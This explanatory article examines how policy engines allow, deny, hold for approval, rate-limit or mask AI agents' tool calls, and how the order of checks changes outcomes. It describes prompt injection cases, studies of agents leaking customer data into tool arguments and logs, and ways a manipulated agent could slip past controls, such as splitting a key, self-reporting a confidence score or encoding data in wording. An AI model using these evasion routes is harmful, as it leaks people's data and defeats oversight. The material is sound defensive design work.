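# Allow, deny, approval and data-masking policies for AI agent actions after threat detection

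## What happens between an agent's request and its execution

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database search or a mail program, and a tool call is the agent's structured request to run it with particular arguments. The model only produces text, so another program has to read the request and carry it out, and a developer can place a check between the two. The component that decides what happens at this check, called a policy engine, may allow the call, refuse it, limit its rate, send it to a person for approval, or mask part of its content. It often bases this decision on the findings of a detector that has already searched for sensitive data or signs of attack.

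For example, a company's customer-support agent might read tickets, look up customer records and write replies. While working on a ticket, the agent proposes to call `send_email` with a recipient outside the company. The message contains the customer's name, her nine-digit identity number (987-65-4321) and an access key to the company's systems. Before the email is sent, a detector reports a likely prompt injection, meaning that somebody may have planted instructions in the text the agent read.

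### The path of one call

An agent needs information about the available tools before it can propose an action. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the task, a description of each tool with a schema of the arguments it accepts, and the results of earlier steps. The model then answers in plain language or with a tool call. Many companies connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it has become the de facto standard for business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

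Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a call consists of a tool's name and a set of named arguments. The support agent's call would name `send_email` and give a recipient, a subject and a body. A program can check that the recipient and the body are text, as the schema requires. Dong and colleagues call this syntactic validity and distinguish it from semantic authorisation, which is whether the task, the purpose and the destination permit this operation with this information. The proposed email passes the syntactic test, as would almost any email used to steal data.

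The call then reaches an enforcement point, the place in the software that can stop it. This may be a proxy between the agent and the mail server, or a hook, which is code that the agent's own software runs at a fixed moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has hooks that developers can use to block a command before it executes. The enforcement point passes the call to the detectors, which return their findings. The policy engine makes a decision based on the findings, the call and its context, and the enforcement point carries it out.

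If the engine allows the call, the mail server sends the message and returns a result, which goes into the model's context, and the loop starts again. The agent also has to be told when a call is refused. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a monitor that can hold back an action's effects until a decision is made, explains that an agent that never learns of the refusal will carry on as if the action had taken place. MCP has an error format that the model can read, so it can correct its arguments and try again. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but after a refusal on security grounds, a manipulated agent can also learn from a detailed error message what to change.

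Data can leak along this path through the arguments sent out, the results read back, the final answer and the logs. Leaks through results are easier to overlook than leaks through arguments. A lookup may return the customer's whole record when the agent needed only a subscription date, and every later call can then copy from it. If an outside provider hosts the model, the record has already left the company. A log that stores full arguments keeps a copy of the identity number even when the engine blocks the email.

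*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) counts seven such channels, adding messages between agents, shared memory and stored files. A side test ran 100 scenarios on each of five models, all from 2024. The agents put sensitive data that the task did not require into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs leaked more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, data leaked through arguments in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%. In more than 65% of scenarios, data leaked through one of these two channels but not through the final answer. The paper counts any unneeded field as a leak, whether or not an outsider ever read it, and newer models may well behave differently, so the percentages should not be generalized far. But a company that filters only what the customer sees would have missed most of these leaks, and that problem does not depend on the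 exact rate.

### Prompt injection, and why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow instructions in text it should treat as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In SQL injection, a similar attack known for decades, a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Engineers can reliably prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from everything before it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent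 prompt injection. He also distrusts filters for known attack phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit, and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

The model will often follow a rule written into the agent's prompt, such as "never send identity numbers outside the company". But the rule is then in the same stream of text as the attacker's instruction, and the model may follow that instruction instead.

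Dong and colleagues tested whether a privacy rule in the prompt keeps a model from leaking customer data in a tool call. They gave five models an invented customer profile and asked each to draft a product offer as a tool call. In most sessions, a planted memo also claimed, with rising insistence, that the call had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The privacy rule ranged from none at all to an explicit ban that took precedence over any memo. With no visible rule, 20 of 30 sessions leaked at least one protected value. Under the strictest rule, 8 of 30 still did. All 8 were among the 18 sessions with the three Claude configurations, while leaks from both DeepSeek configurations fell to zero.

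The test was small, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and rule. The researchers captured the proposed calls but did not execute them. The scoring may also understate leaks by Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced readable arguments in only 14 of its 24 sessions, because an unreadable response could not count as a leak. These limitations do not make the prompt a reliable means of enforcement. If a control works perfectly on one model and fails on the next, its success depends on the model, and the company would have to test it again with every upgrade.

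### Findings and decisions

A detector produces a finding, which is a label such as "likely prompt injection" or "nine-digit identity number in the body", perhaps with a score and a position in the text. The finding does not determine what should happen to the email.

One reason is that findings can be wrong. El Yagoubi and colleagues mention a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, that a pattern-matching detector mistakes for an American social security number. A support agent that regularly quotes such ticket numbers would keep triggering the detector.

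The other reason is that the same correct finding can call for opposite decisions. Dong and colleagues write authorisation as a function, `allow(s, d, p, r, f)`, where *s* is the source of a piece of data, *d* the data, *p* the purpose of the call, *r* the recipient and *f* the field that carries the data. A violation occurs when the model has *d* in its context and puts it into *f*, and the function returns false. In the support case, *d* is the identity number, *s* the customer's record, *p* answering a ticket, *r* the outside address and *f* the body of the email. If *r* were instead the company's own identity-checking service, the detector would return the same finding, but the sensible decision might be to allow the call.

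Keeping the finding separate from the decision also makes a system easier to repair. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that work in a computer's terminal. One part of the engine infers what a command does and another applies the policy, so developers can improve the inference without changing the rules. Many production systems instead use a second language model to review each proposed command, and its answer combines the finding and the decision. When such a system lets a bad email out, it is hard to tell whether the model failed to detect the danger or detected it and classified it as acceptable.

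### Data loss prevention and the methods of masking

Data loss prevention (DLP), which finds sensitive data and stops its unauthorised disclosure, is older than AI agents. Companies first applied it to their own staff. Network products monitored traffic, especially email, as it left the organisation. Endpoint products ran on laptops and servers and could stop a user from printing a file or copying it to a memory stick. Other products searched stored files. All these products identified sensitive content by fixed patterns, exact comparison with a list of known values, or fingerprints of protected documents. Some vendors called this "extrusion prevention", as the counterpart of intrusion prevention.

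False alarms were a problem for these products from early on. A rule broad enough to catch every card number also stops legitimate mail, and security staff then have to review the alerts by hand. One remedy was to remove the part of a message that triggered the rule and deliver the rest. Masking in agent systems grew out of this idea and takes several forms, which can be compared using the support customer's identity number.

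| Method | What the recipient reads instead of 987-65-4321 |
|---|---|
| Redaction | `ID NUMBER REMOVED` |
| Pseudonymisation | `CUSTOMER-0417` |
| Format-preserving replacement | `902-31-7756` |

Redaction replaces the value with a label. It reveals the least, but the recipient cannot tell whether two messages concern the same person. Pseudonymisation uses the same stand-in wherever the value occurs, so the recipient can still connect the messages, and an authorised party with access to the mapping may be able to restore the original. Format-preserving replacement is usually a form of pseudonymisation in which the stand-in keeps the original's format, such as nine digits with two hyphens, so software that requires that format will accept it. However, a reader may mistake the stand-in for a real number, and it may happen to match one that belongs to someone else.

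A stand-in for the access key would not grant access, so any form of masking defeats the purpose of the message if the recipient legitimately needs the key. Otherwise, plain redaction is enough.

### The reference monitor

A policy engine can only control actions that pass through it, so it needs a guarantee that every action does. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), produced with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, sets out what that guarantee requires. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried most about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent influenced by a planted instruction is in much the same position.

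Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions. In discussing certification, Anderson adds that it must be impossible to circumvent, which later accounts usually list as a separate requirement. He then judged Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, by this standard. It suspended its memory checks while the system itself acted on a user's behalf, so the checks did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

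A monitor at the level of tool calls detects only the actions that an agent declares, according to *Kairos*. If the support agent can also run scripts, a script could open its own connection to a mail server without triggering a hook on `send_email`. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor on the host machine, where all input and output has to pass. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system.

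Protection against tampering depends partly on who holds which powers. In *Agenra* (2026), the agent may request a call but may not change the policy or issue approvals. *Tether* uses Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove properties such as that an agent cannot bypass a required policy. *AgentBouncer* is weaker on verification because it uses a language model to judge whether any request outside its fixed rules is necessary and safe, and no one can test a language model completely.

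Even a monitor that met every requirement would enforce only the policy it has. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address. The monitor follows its lookup rule correctly, but the message goes to the wrong person.

### What could happen to the email

Dong and colleagues list four things that the software can do with a proposed call: execute it, block it, remove the unauthorised field, or ask for confirmation. With rate limits added, the company has these options for the support agent's email:

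- Allow it. The outside address may simply be the customer's own, and the detector may be wrong about the injection.
- Deny it. Nothing leaves the company, and if the detector was wrong a customer waits for a reply that never comes.
- Limit the rate. A cap on outgoing mail would contain a flood of messages, though a single email is enough to give away an access key.
- Hold it for approval. *Kairos* argues for holding on the ground that a monitor restricted to yes and no must err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. The person who approves has to see the arguments to judge them, and then sees the identity number too.
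- Mask the number and the key, and send the rest. The message still goes to an address that an attacker may have chosen.

Several rules may apply to the same request. For example, one may deny any email after an injection is detected, another may allow replies to customers, and a third may mask identity numbers. The engine then needs a rule of precedence to decide which prevails.

### The kinds of evidence

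The evidence for claims about these controls varies widely in kind and strength. A formal proof covers every input, which no test can do, but it holds only under its assumptions. *Agenra*, whose core has such proofs, assumes that tools have only the effects they declare. Published specifications describe how systems should behave, but they don't show how many products comply. MCP, for example, requires servers to limit the rate of calls and says that a person should always be able to deny one.

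Controlled experiments measure success and failure rates for the models and tasks that the researchers chose. Studies of human approvers measure how often people catch a bad request, though people may take more care when they know they are being watched. Surveys collect what organisations report about themselves, and incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and was willing to publish, so neither gives a dependable rate of harm. Audit records give the most direct evidence about a deployed system because they store its actual findings and decisions, but they omit any action that bypassed the enforcement point.

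## How decisions combine, and when their order changes the result

Suppose the support agent's company has written three rules for outgoing email, in this order:

1. Allow replies to a customer with an open ticket.
2. Hold any email to an outside address for approval.
3. Deny any email after a detector has reported a likely prompt injection.

All three apply to the email that contains the identity number and the access key, so the outcome depends on the engine's precedence rule.

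### First match, deny-overrides and most restrictive wins

Under first match, the engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Rule 1 matches, so the engine allows the email without checking the rule about injections. Under deny-overrides, the engine checks every rule and denies the action if any applicable rule denies it. Most restrictive wins extends this to more than two outcomes. The company ranks the outcomes, for example allow < hold < deny, and the engine chooses the highest-ranked outcome from the applicable rules.

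XACML, a standard language for access policies, has combining algorithms for two of these methods, deny-overrides and first match, which it calls "first-applicable". Both are in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) and remain in ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024). An XACML rule's effect can be Permit or Deny but not "hold", so the table leaves rule 2 out under deny-overrides.

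| Rule of precedence | Email with an injection finding | Same email without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Allow | Allow |
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Allow |
| Most restrictive wins | Deny | Hold for approval |

The "most restrictive wins" method gives the same result in any rule order because it takes the highest rank among the matching rules, while the result of first match depends on the order. If the company reverses its list, first match denies the email with the finding and holds the one without it, as "most restrictive wins" also does. The two methods always agree when the rules run from strictest to most lenient. But someone who later adds a broad permission at the top of a first-match list can disable every deny rule below it without editing any of them.

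First match handles exceptions more easily than deny-overrides. "Deny all outside mail, except to our auditor" takes two rules, the exception followed by the ban. Under deny-overrides, a separate permission for the auditor has no effect, so the company has to write the exception into the ban itself. The bans become long and hard to read when several departments need exceptions. Deny-overrides still seems better for controls against attacks, because people are more likely to notice its mistakes. If someone forgets an exception, a legitimate email is blocked and somebody complains. Under first match, a ban placed below a conflicting permission fails without any warning.

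### Cedar's guarantee and a gap in it

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a policy language from Amazon Web Services with deny-overrides built in. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids, and it specifies who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. If S is the set of policies that a request satisfies, the engine decides as follows:

`allow if forbids(S) = ∅ and permits(S) ≠ ∅, otherwise deny`

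Cedar allows a request only if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, so a request that no policy mentions is denied. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove that Cedar always enforces both conditions. In their example, one policy in a to-do-list application permits every user to create a list and another forbids interns to do so. An intern's request satisfies both policies and is denied. Evaluating a Cedar policy has no side effects, so the order of evaluation doesn't change the result.

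A policy that fails with an error does not count as satisfied, and the engine ignores it, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Suppose the company's ban reads an injection score that the detector normally supplies. If the detector times out and the score is missing, the ban fails with an error, the permission for customer replies stands, and the email goes out. The theorem still holds, but the control has failed open, meaning that it permitted an action because a check could not finish. The company can avoid this by writing the policy so that a missing score counts against the email:

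```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context has score && context.score < 50 };
```

Without a score, the condition after `unless` is false and the ban applies. Cedar's optional validator catches a policy that reads the score without checking that it exists, before the policy is used, if the company has declared the score as a field that may be absent. The engine also returns the identifiers of any policies that failed to evaluate, so the enforcement point can refuse the call if any did.

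### Why masking needs a second part of the decision

Now the company adds a fourth rule, which masks identity numbers in outgoing mail. Masking is hard to place on the scale from allow to deny because it changes the action itself, while allow, hold and deny determine whether the action happens. If masking ranks below a hold, the engine may drop the masking and keep the hold, and an approver who accepts the email then releases the number. If masking ranks above a hold, the masked email goes out before anyone can stop it, to an address that an attacker may have chosen.

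A full decision therefore has two parts, a verdict and a transformation, such as "hold, and replace the identity number". The engine can take the strictest verdict and collect the transformations from all the applicable rules. XACML can represent both parts, because OASIS defines a decision as Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable, with optional obligations and advice. An obligation is an operation that the enforcement point should perform when enforcing the decision, and advice is supplementary information.

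Masking has to be an obligation. If the enforcement point cannot mask the email, it should block it, because the company never agreed to send it unmasked. A draft of XACML 4.0 from OASIS merges obligations and advice into one element, distinguished by an attribute named `IsObligation`. Setting that attribute to the wrong value would make required masking optional.

Transformations can also conflict. One rule might replace the identity number with `CUSTOMER-0417`, and another might redact every nine-digit number. The rule that runs first determines the result, because it removes the number the other would match. Masks on separate fields do not conflict in this way.

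### What a monitor can enforce by halting, dropping or rewriting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it before it violates a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the program does later can repair it. His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor terminates a program that attempts one. Several such monitors in tandem work like deny-overrides, enforcing all their policies at once because an action goes through only if every monitor accepts it.

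A policy that an email must reveal nothing about the identity number is not a safety property, because compliance depends on what the agent would have written if the number had been different, and a monitor observes only what it did write. A manipulated agent could encode a digit in its choice of greeting, and no single email would look wrong. A monitor can enforce only a stricter policy that blocks such leaks along with some harmless behaviour. For the support agent, "no email after reading a customer record" would block nearly every reply.

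Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more powers. They model it as an automaton, an abstract machine with states, which reads the program's sequence of actions and outputs a possibly different sequence. There are four kinds, each of which has a counterpart in the support case:

- A truncation automaton can only stop the program, as when the company ends the agent's session.
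- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions. This is an ordinary denial, after which the agent carries on.
- An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions, such as a notice to the security team.
- An edit automaton can do all of these. To mask an email, it drops the original and inserts the changed version. To hold one for approval, it drops the email and inserts it again once a person accepts.

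Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for enforcement. Soundness means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the policy, so a monitor that blocks everything is sound but useless. Transparency means that actions that already obeyed the policy keep their meaning. The strictest standard in the paper, precise enforcement, also requires the monitor to pass on valid actions without delay, so holding a harmless email for approval fails it. Another standard, effective enforcement, accepts a changed sequence of actions if it is equivalent to the original. A company using this standard would have to decide whether a reply that arrives two hours late is equivalent to a prompt one.

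Letting a monitor rewrite actions does not always let it enforce more policies. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) proves that if a program may attempt any actions in any order, even an edit automaton, which can suppress and insert actions, can precisely enforce only safety properties. An agent is close to such a program because its model can propose any sequence of calls. Masking still helps in practice because the customer gets an answer.

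Monitors built as edit automata do not always combine safely. Bauer and colleagues point out that one may insert actions that violate the policy of another that ran before it. For example, one monitor might block an email containing an access key, and the next might send a copy of every blocked email to an outside security firm, disclosing the key. Two monitors can run in sequence without this risk if they operate on entirely separate actions.

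### Layers of rules in Agentao

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a runtime, the software that runs an agent and carries out its calls. Its decision function is:

`D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}`

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the runtime's current state and P the policy. PROMPT means the call requires approval. Transforming the call is not one of the possible outputs. Agentao sanitises tool results, but the published procedure executes an accepted call with the arguments the model proposed.

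Agentao's rules come from several sources, and the runtime checks them in this order:

1. Fixed safety checks deny the most dangerous calls, and read-only mode denies any tool that can change something.
2. Deny rules for the current run apply next.
3. The host application's rules follow, by first match.
4. The rules of the current permission mode come after them, also by first match.
5. If no rule has matched, a call to a tool marked as needing confirmation goes to a person. Any other call runs.

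This procedure uses deny-overrides at the top and first match below it. A broad permission therefore cannot cancel a restriction on the current run, but a permission from the host application cancels a mode rule that would have sent the call to a person. In the last step, a call that no rule mentions will usually run, which is the opposite of Cedar's default. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, and it rejects malformed calls and unknown tools. But a known tool runs without approval if its description wrongly omits the confirmation mark. They acknowledge that tool descriptions may be incomplete or manipulated, and they report no measurements of how well the system works.

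In one of its examples, the policy allows a support agent's reply if an argument called `confidence` is at least 0.9 and otherwise denies it. The model fills in that argument itself, so a manipulated model can write 0.99. The engine should take such a value from a source that the agent cannot write to.

The timing of decisions can also cause trouble. Agentao's procedure decides on all the calls in a model reply before running any of them, and updates the state afterwards. If a reply contains a file read and a send, the engine decides on both while the state still shows no file read, so Schneider's ban on sending after a file read would let both through. The model wrote the message before seeing the file, which limits the damage, but the message could still name the file as an attachment.

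### Detection before and after masking

Two steps commute if swapping them never changes the result, so one counterexample is enough to prove that they do not. Take an email *x*, a masking function *M* and a detector *D* that returns a set of findings. After both steps, the engine has a text and some findings:

- Detect, then mask: (*M*(*x*), *D*(*x*))
- Mask, then detect: (*M*(*x*), *D*(*M*(*x*)))

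Running detection *D* before or after masking *M* produces the same text, but it produces the same findings only if *D*(*x*) = *D*(*M*(*x*)). For example, if *x* is the support agent's email and *M* redacts the access key, then *D*(*x*) includes "access key in the body" and *D*(*M*(*x*)) does not.

Suppose the company denies any email that would send an access key outside the company, and alerts its security team. If detection runs first, the engine blocks the email and alerts the team. If masking runs first, it replaces the key with `KEY REMOVED`, so detection finds no key and the email goes to the attacker. The key is safe, but nobody at the company learns that a manipulated agent tried to send it. The attacker learns that the agent's emails get through and can try again with the key in a form the masking software does not recognise.

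Format-preserving replacement causes the opposite mistake, a false positive. The stand-in 902-31-7756 still looks like an identity number, so a detector that runs after masking flags it, and the engine may deny an email that contains nothing sensitive.

The masking software has to find the key before replacing it, so the alarm can still be raised if the software reports that finding to the policy engine. This is only a partial remedy, because some detectors need the value itself. For example, a detector can't check whether an identity number belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket once the number has been redacted.

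### When the detector belongs to someone else

The best reason to mask first is that an outside provider may run the detector. Sending it raw text would expose the identity number and the key to the provider before the policy engine makes a decision. If company policy forbids sharing identity numbers externally, this would violate it.

A common-sense compromise is to run a local detector *L* on the raw text and an external detector *E* on the masked text, and to keep the findings of both:

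`findings = L(x) ∪ E(M(x))`

This never produces fewer findings than the local detector alone. How well it protects the company depends on what the email contains:

- If the key appears in its usual form, the local detector reports it and the provider receives only a label. The company keeps both its secret and its alarm.
- A manipulated agent might split the key into two halves with a sentence between them. If the local detector and the masking software look for the same patterns, both miss it, and the provider receives the whole key. The external detector may well recognise it, but the disclosure has already happened.
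- The recipient's address might be on the provider's list of known attackers. If the masking software has replaced all addresses with stand-ins, the external detector cannot look it up, and the local detector does not have the list. Neither reports anything.

The company can fix the last problem by leaving the recipient's domain unmasked, if its policy permits. The split key is harder to fix, because any secret that the local masking software misses goes to the provider. The compromise is better than either simple order only if that software finds most secrets, which the company would need to measure.

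### Why a clean result should not loosen a deny

Suppose the company bans customer data in outside email, and someone proposes lifting the ban whenever the detector finds nothing. An attacker would then only have to get past the detector. An attacker who can try repeatedly will find wording that produces a clean result, so a clean result is poor evidence that the email is safe. If masking runs before detection, the evidence is even weaker, because the masking software may have removed what the detector would have caught. The ban may also depend on something the detector never examined, such as the recipient.

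Additional findings on a call should never make the decision more lenient, and an absence of findings should leave the other rules unchanged. Agentao's plugins can make decisions stricter by denying a call, sending an allowed call for confirmation or adding restrictions.

If the company's rule is "no email leaves without a scan", a completed scan with a clean result satisfies the rule and ends the hold that the rule caused, but any ban for another reason stays in force.

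### Binding an approval to what runs

An approval is meaningful only if the software carries out the action the person approved. Masking can make the two actions differ, depending on where it happens.

| Sequence | What the person accepts | What the mail server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, then mask | Original email | Masked email |
| Mask, then approve | Masked email | Masked email |
| Mask only the approver's view | Masked email | Original email |

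When approval comes before masking, the email sent differs from the one the approver accepted. The change usually makes the email safer, but the masking software might misclassify the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321 as an identity number, and the customer would get a reply without its reference.

Masking data only in the approver's view is the most dangerous arrangement. The approver sees `ID NUMBER REMOVED`, reasonably concludes that the email is harmless and approves it, and the server sends the email with the real number in it. A developer could build this by accident if they treat masking as a feature of the approval screen.

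If masking comes before approval and the server sends the masked version, the approver sees what is sent. This does not work when the recipient needs the unmasked value, as the company's identity-checking service does. The approver could then see a description instead, such as "the identity number of the customer on this ticket", but the software must ensure that the approval covers only that number.

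The enforcement point can use a hash to check that the call it runs is the one that was approved. A hash is a short value that changes if any character of the content changes. After all masking is complete, the enforcement point computes a hash of the tool's name and its exact final arguments, including any values that the approver sees only as a description. The approval stores this hash. Just before execution, the enforcement point computes the hash again and refuses the call if the two differ. Each approval should work only once, or the agent could reuse it to send the same email many times.

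The hash must cover the actual address, because a name such as "customer" may resolve to a different address by the time the email is sent. The hash also needs a secret key. Without one, somebody who knew the hash and the rest of the email could find a missing nine-digit number by trying all one billion possibilities.

Agentao's runtime asks for confirmation of a call and then executes that same call. A developer who added masking for outgoing arguments would have to apply it before the confirmation so that the executed call still matches the confirmed one.

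### Whether denied calls count towards a rate limit

Rate limits raise the same question of order. A common method is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second, and each call takes one. If the bucket held *T*(*t₀*) tokens at time *t₀* and no call has taken one since, the number at time *t* is:

`T(t) = min(B, T(t₀) + r · (t − t₀))`

A call passes if *T*(*t*) is at least 1. For a limit of ten calls a minute, *r* is 1/6 per second, and *B* might be 10. A full bucket then permits ten calls at once and ten more as it refills over the next minute, so twenty calls can pass in the first minute.

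Suppose the rate limit comes before the policy engine, so that denied calls count. A planted instruction makes the agent propose ten forbidden emails in a burst. The engine denies all ten, but they empty the bucket. Because the bucket refills at one token every six seconds, a legitimate reply immediately afterwards has to wait six seconds. That delay hardly matters to a customer, but if the forbidden proposals continue, they can take each new token as it arrives, and the reply may wait indefinitely.

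If the limit comes after the engine, only allowed calls take tokens, and the legitimate reply goes out at once. But nothing limits the denied calls. An agent that proposes ten calls a second makes 600 attempts a minute, and each one is another chance to find wording that the detector misses. The company also has to run the detector on all 600.

The company could solve most of this with two buckets, one permitting ten executed emails a minute and the other permitting, say, sixty attempts. A burst of ten denials then delays nobody, and an attacker can try only a limited number of wordings each minute. The company still cannot promise that every legitimate reply will leave within six seconds. Schneider considered a similar guarantee, that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds for a resource, and showed that no monitor of his type can enforce it, because stopping a program does not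 stop time from passing.

### What the proofs leave out

Formal results about policy engines depend on how well their terms match the real system. Schneider's ban on sending after a file read works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including obscure low-level ones. Cutler and colleagues proved their theorems about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but companies use a separate engine written in Rust. The team tests both on many random inputs, which gives good evidence that the two programs match but doesn't prove it.

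The largest omission is detector error. Cedar's theorem guarantees a denial when the conditions of a ban are true. If the ban depends on a finding and the detector misses the identity number, the condition is false and the theorem does not guarantee that the email is denied. In the terms of Ligatti and colleagues, a missed secret makes enforcement unsound. Enforcement also stops being transparent if a false alarm makes the monitor change or block an email that obeyed the policy.

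Adding a second detector reduces one type of error, missed attacks or false alarms, but increases the other. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless emails, and their errors are independent. If the engine denies an email when either detector flags it, only 1% of attacks get through, because both detectors have to miss them. But the engine also denies 9.75% of harmless emails, almost twice as many as with one detector. The 1% figure is too low in practice, since detectors that look for similar signs tend to miss the same attacks, and an attacker will search for wording that gets past both.

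## The order of checks in published policy engines

A company that adopts an existing policy engine also adopts its order of checks. Published designs differ in that order and in what happens when no rule applies or a check cannot finish.

Specifications and product documentation do not prove how the code behaves, though some are easier to check than others. AI Agent Assembly's *Protection and enforcement* names the source file behind most of its claims, so a developer can compare the description with the code. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* gives a small program that anyone can run, along with its expected output. Customers of a commercial gateway usually have to send it test traffic and see how it responds.

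### Agent Identity Protocol: a person decides before the scan

The Agent Identity Protocol, or AIP, puts a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools. Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes a different protocol under the same name, for decentralized identity and delegation. The documentation of the proxy design gives these steps for each call:

1. The proxy checks the agent's identity token, if the policy requires one.
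2. It checks that the policy permits this type of request, such as calling a tool or listing the tools available.
3. It looks for the tool on a list of allowed tools and denies the call if the tool is missing.
4. It applies the tool's rate limit.
5. It denies the call if any argument contains a protected path, such as the folder with the user's login keys.
6. It compares the arguments with patterns in the policy. A web request might have to go to one of two approved sites.
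7. It reads the rule for this tool, which may block the call, ask a person or let the call continue.
8. It scans the arguments for sensitive data, and on a match it blocks the call, redacts the match or only records a warning.
9. After the tool has run, it scans the result and redacts any matches before the agent reads them.

A person therefore decides at step 7, before the scan at step 8. The support agent's approver would see the full identity number and access key, and would approve an email that the proxy may then change or block. If the proxy blocks it, the review was unnecessary.

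Step 8 is also off by default. Version v1alpha2 of the specification (Arango, 2026) scans results by default but not requests. If a company adds patterns for identity numbers and access keys without changing this setting, it protects what the agent reads, but the email still goes out as the agent wrote it. Once the company turns on request scanning, a match blocks the call unless the policy specifies redaction or a warning. The same action applies to every pattern, so the company cannot mask the identity number and block the access key.

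The earlier steps can stop some attacks without any detector. A pattern that accepts only addresses at the company's own domain would deny the email at step 6. It would also deny every reply to a customer, so a support agent could not use the pattern.

The proxy checks the rate limit before it checks arguments, so a call with a forbidden argument presumably uses up part of the tool's quota even though it is then rejected. Calls to tools that are not on the list are rejected before the rate limit applies. A manipulated agent could therefore propose unlisted tools any number of times, though each attempt would fail.

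### The same protocol in a different order

The proxy in *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) verifies the token, checks the list of tools, reads the tool's rule, validates the arguments, scans them and then asks for approval. Because scanning comes before approval, the approver sees the masked email, and the proxy sends that same version. Cao and Arango Gutierrez submitted a version of the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

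However, one instruction in the sequence undoes this. If the tool's rule is `ask`, the proxy goes directly from reading the rule to asking for approval, and an approved call goes directly to the tool. Read literally, this instruction lets every call that needs approval skip both the argument check and the scan. Yet Cao and Arango Gutierrez also require the notice to the approver to show the arguments after redaction, which is possible only if the scan has run. A developer could therefore claim to follow the draft whether the proxy masks the identity number before approval or never scans for it.

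The scanning rules have a similar problem, because the proxy reads them in the order the policy lists them and the first match wins. If the company lists "redact identity numbers" above "block access keys", an engine that stops at its first match would redact the identity number in the support agent's email but still send the access key. The example policy in the draft avoids this by listing its blocking rules first, but the policy format doesn't enforce that order.

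The draft and the documentation also conflict in details that affect working software. Error −32005 means an unanswered approval request in the documentation but an invalid timestamp in the draft, so an agent written for one would misread this error under the other. The documentation requires a pattern-matching engine whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The draft specifies PCRE patterns, and PCRE does not guarantee this, so an attacker could stall the proxy with text chosen to make matching extremely slow.

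The AIP Internet-Draft by Cao and Arango Gutierrez is a working document, an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. It is dated March 2026 and has an expiry date of 17 September 2026. A company that wants to use AIP should test which order of checks its own proxy follows.

### AI Agent Assembly: a secret never causes a denial

AI Agent Assembly sends each proposed action through a gateway with seven stages:

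1. Is the agent within its permitted hours?
2. For a network request, is the destination on the list of allowed hosts?
3. Does the policy allow the tool?
4. Is the tool within its rate limit?
5. Does any condition require approval?
6. Does the action contain a credential, or text that matches one of the company's own patterns?
7. Has the agent, its team or its organisation spent its daily or monthly budget?

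Failing stage 1, 2, 3, 4 or 7 leads to a denial. When stage 6 finds a match, the gateway always replaces the secret with a label and lets the action continue, so that the work gets done without the secret leaving.

A false alarm does little harm under this design, because the customer still receives a reply with a label in it. But a correct finding also has little effect. An agent that tries to email an access key to a stranger is probably under somebody else's control, and the design removes the key but still sends the rest of the email.

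In the published flow diagram, a call that requires approval leaves the gateway at stage 5, before the credential scan. A separate component, the runtime, scans every event again, so it may still remove the secret before the email goes out. The diagram does not show whether the approver sees the email before or after this second scan, which matters for the reasons given in the previous section.

A company can write policies for the whole organisation, a team or a single agent. The gateway collects every policy that applies and enforces the most restrictive decision. If several policies require approval, it uses the one with the narrowest scope. Each approval requirement has its own time limit, so a team's limit would presumably replace the company's.

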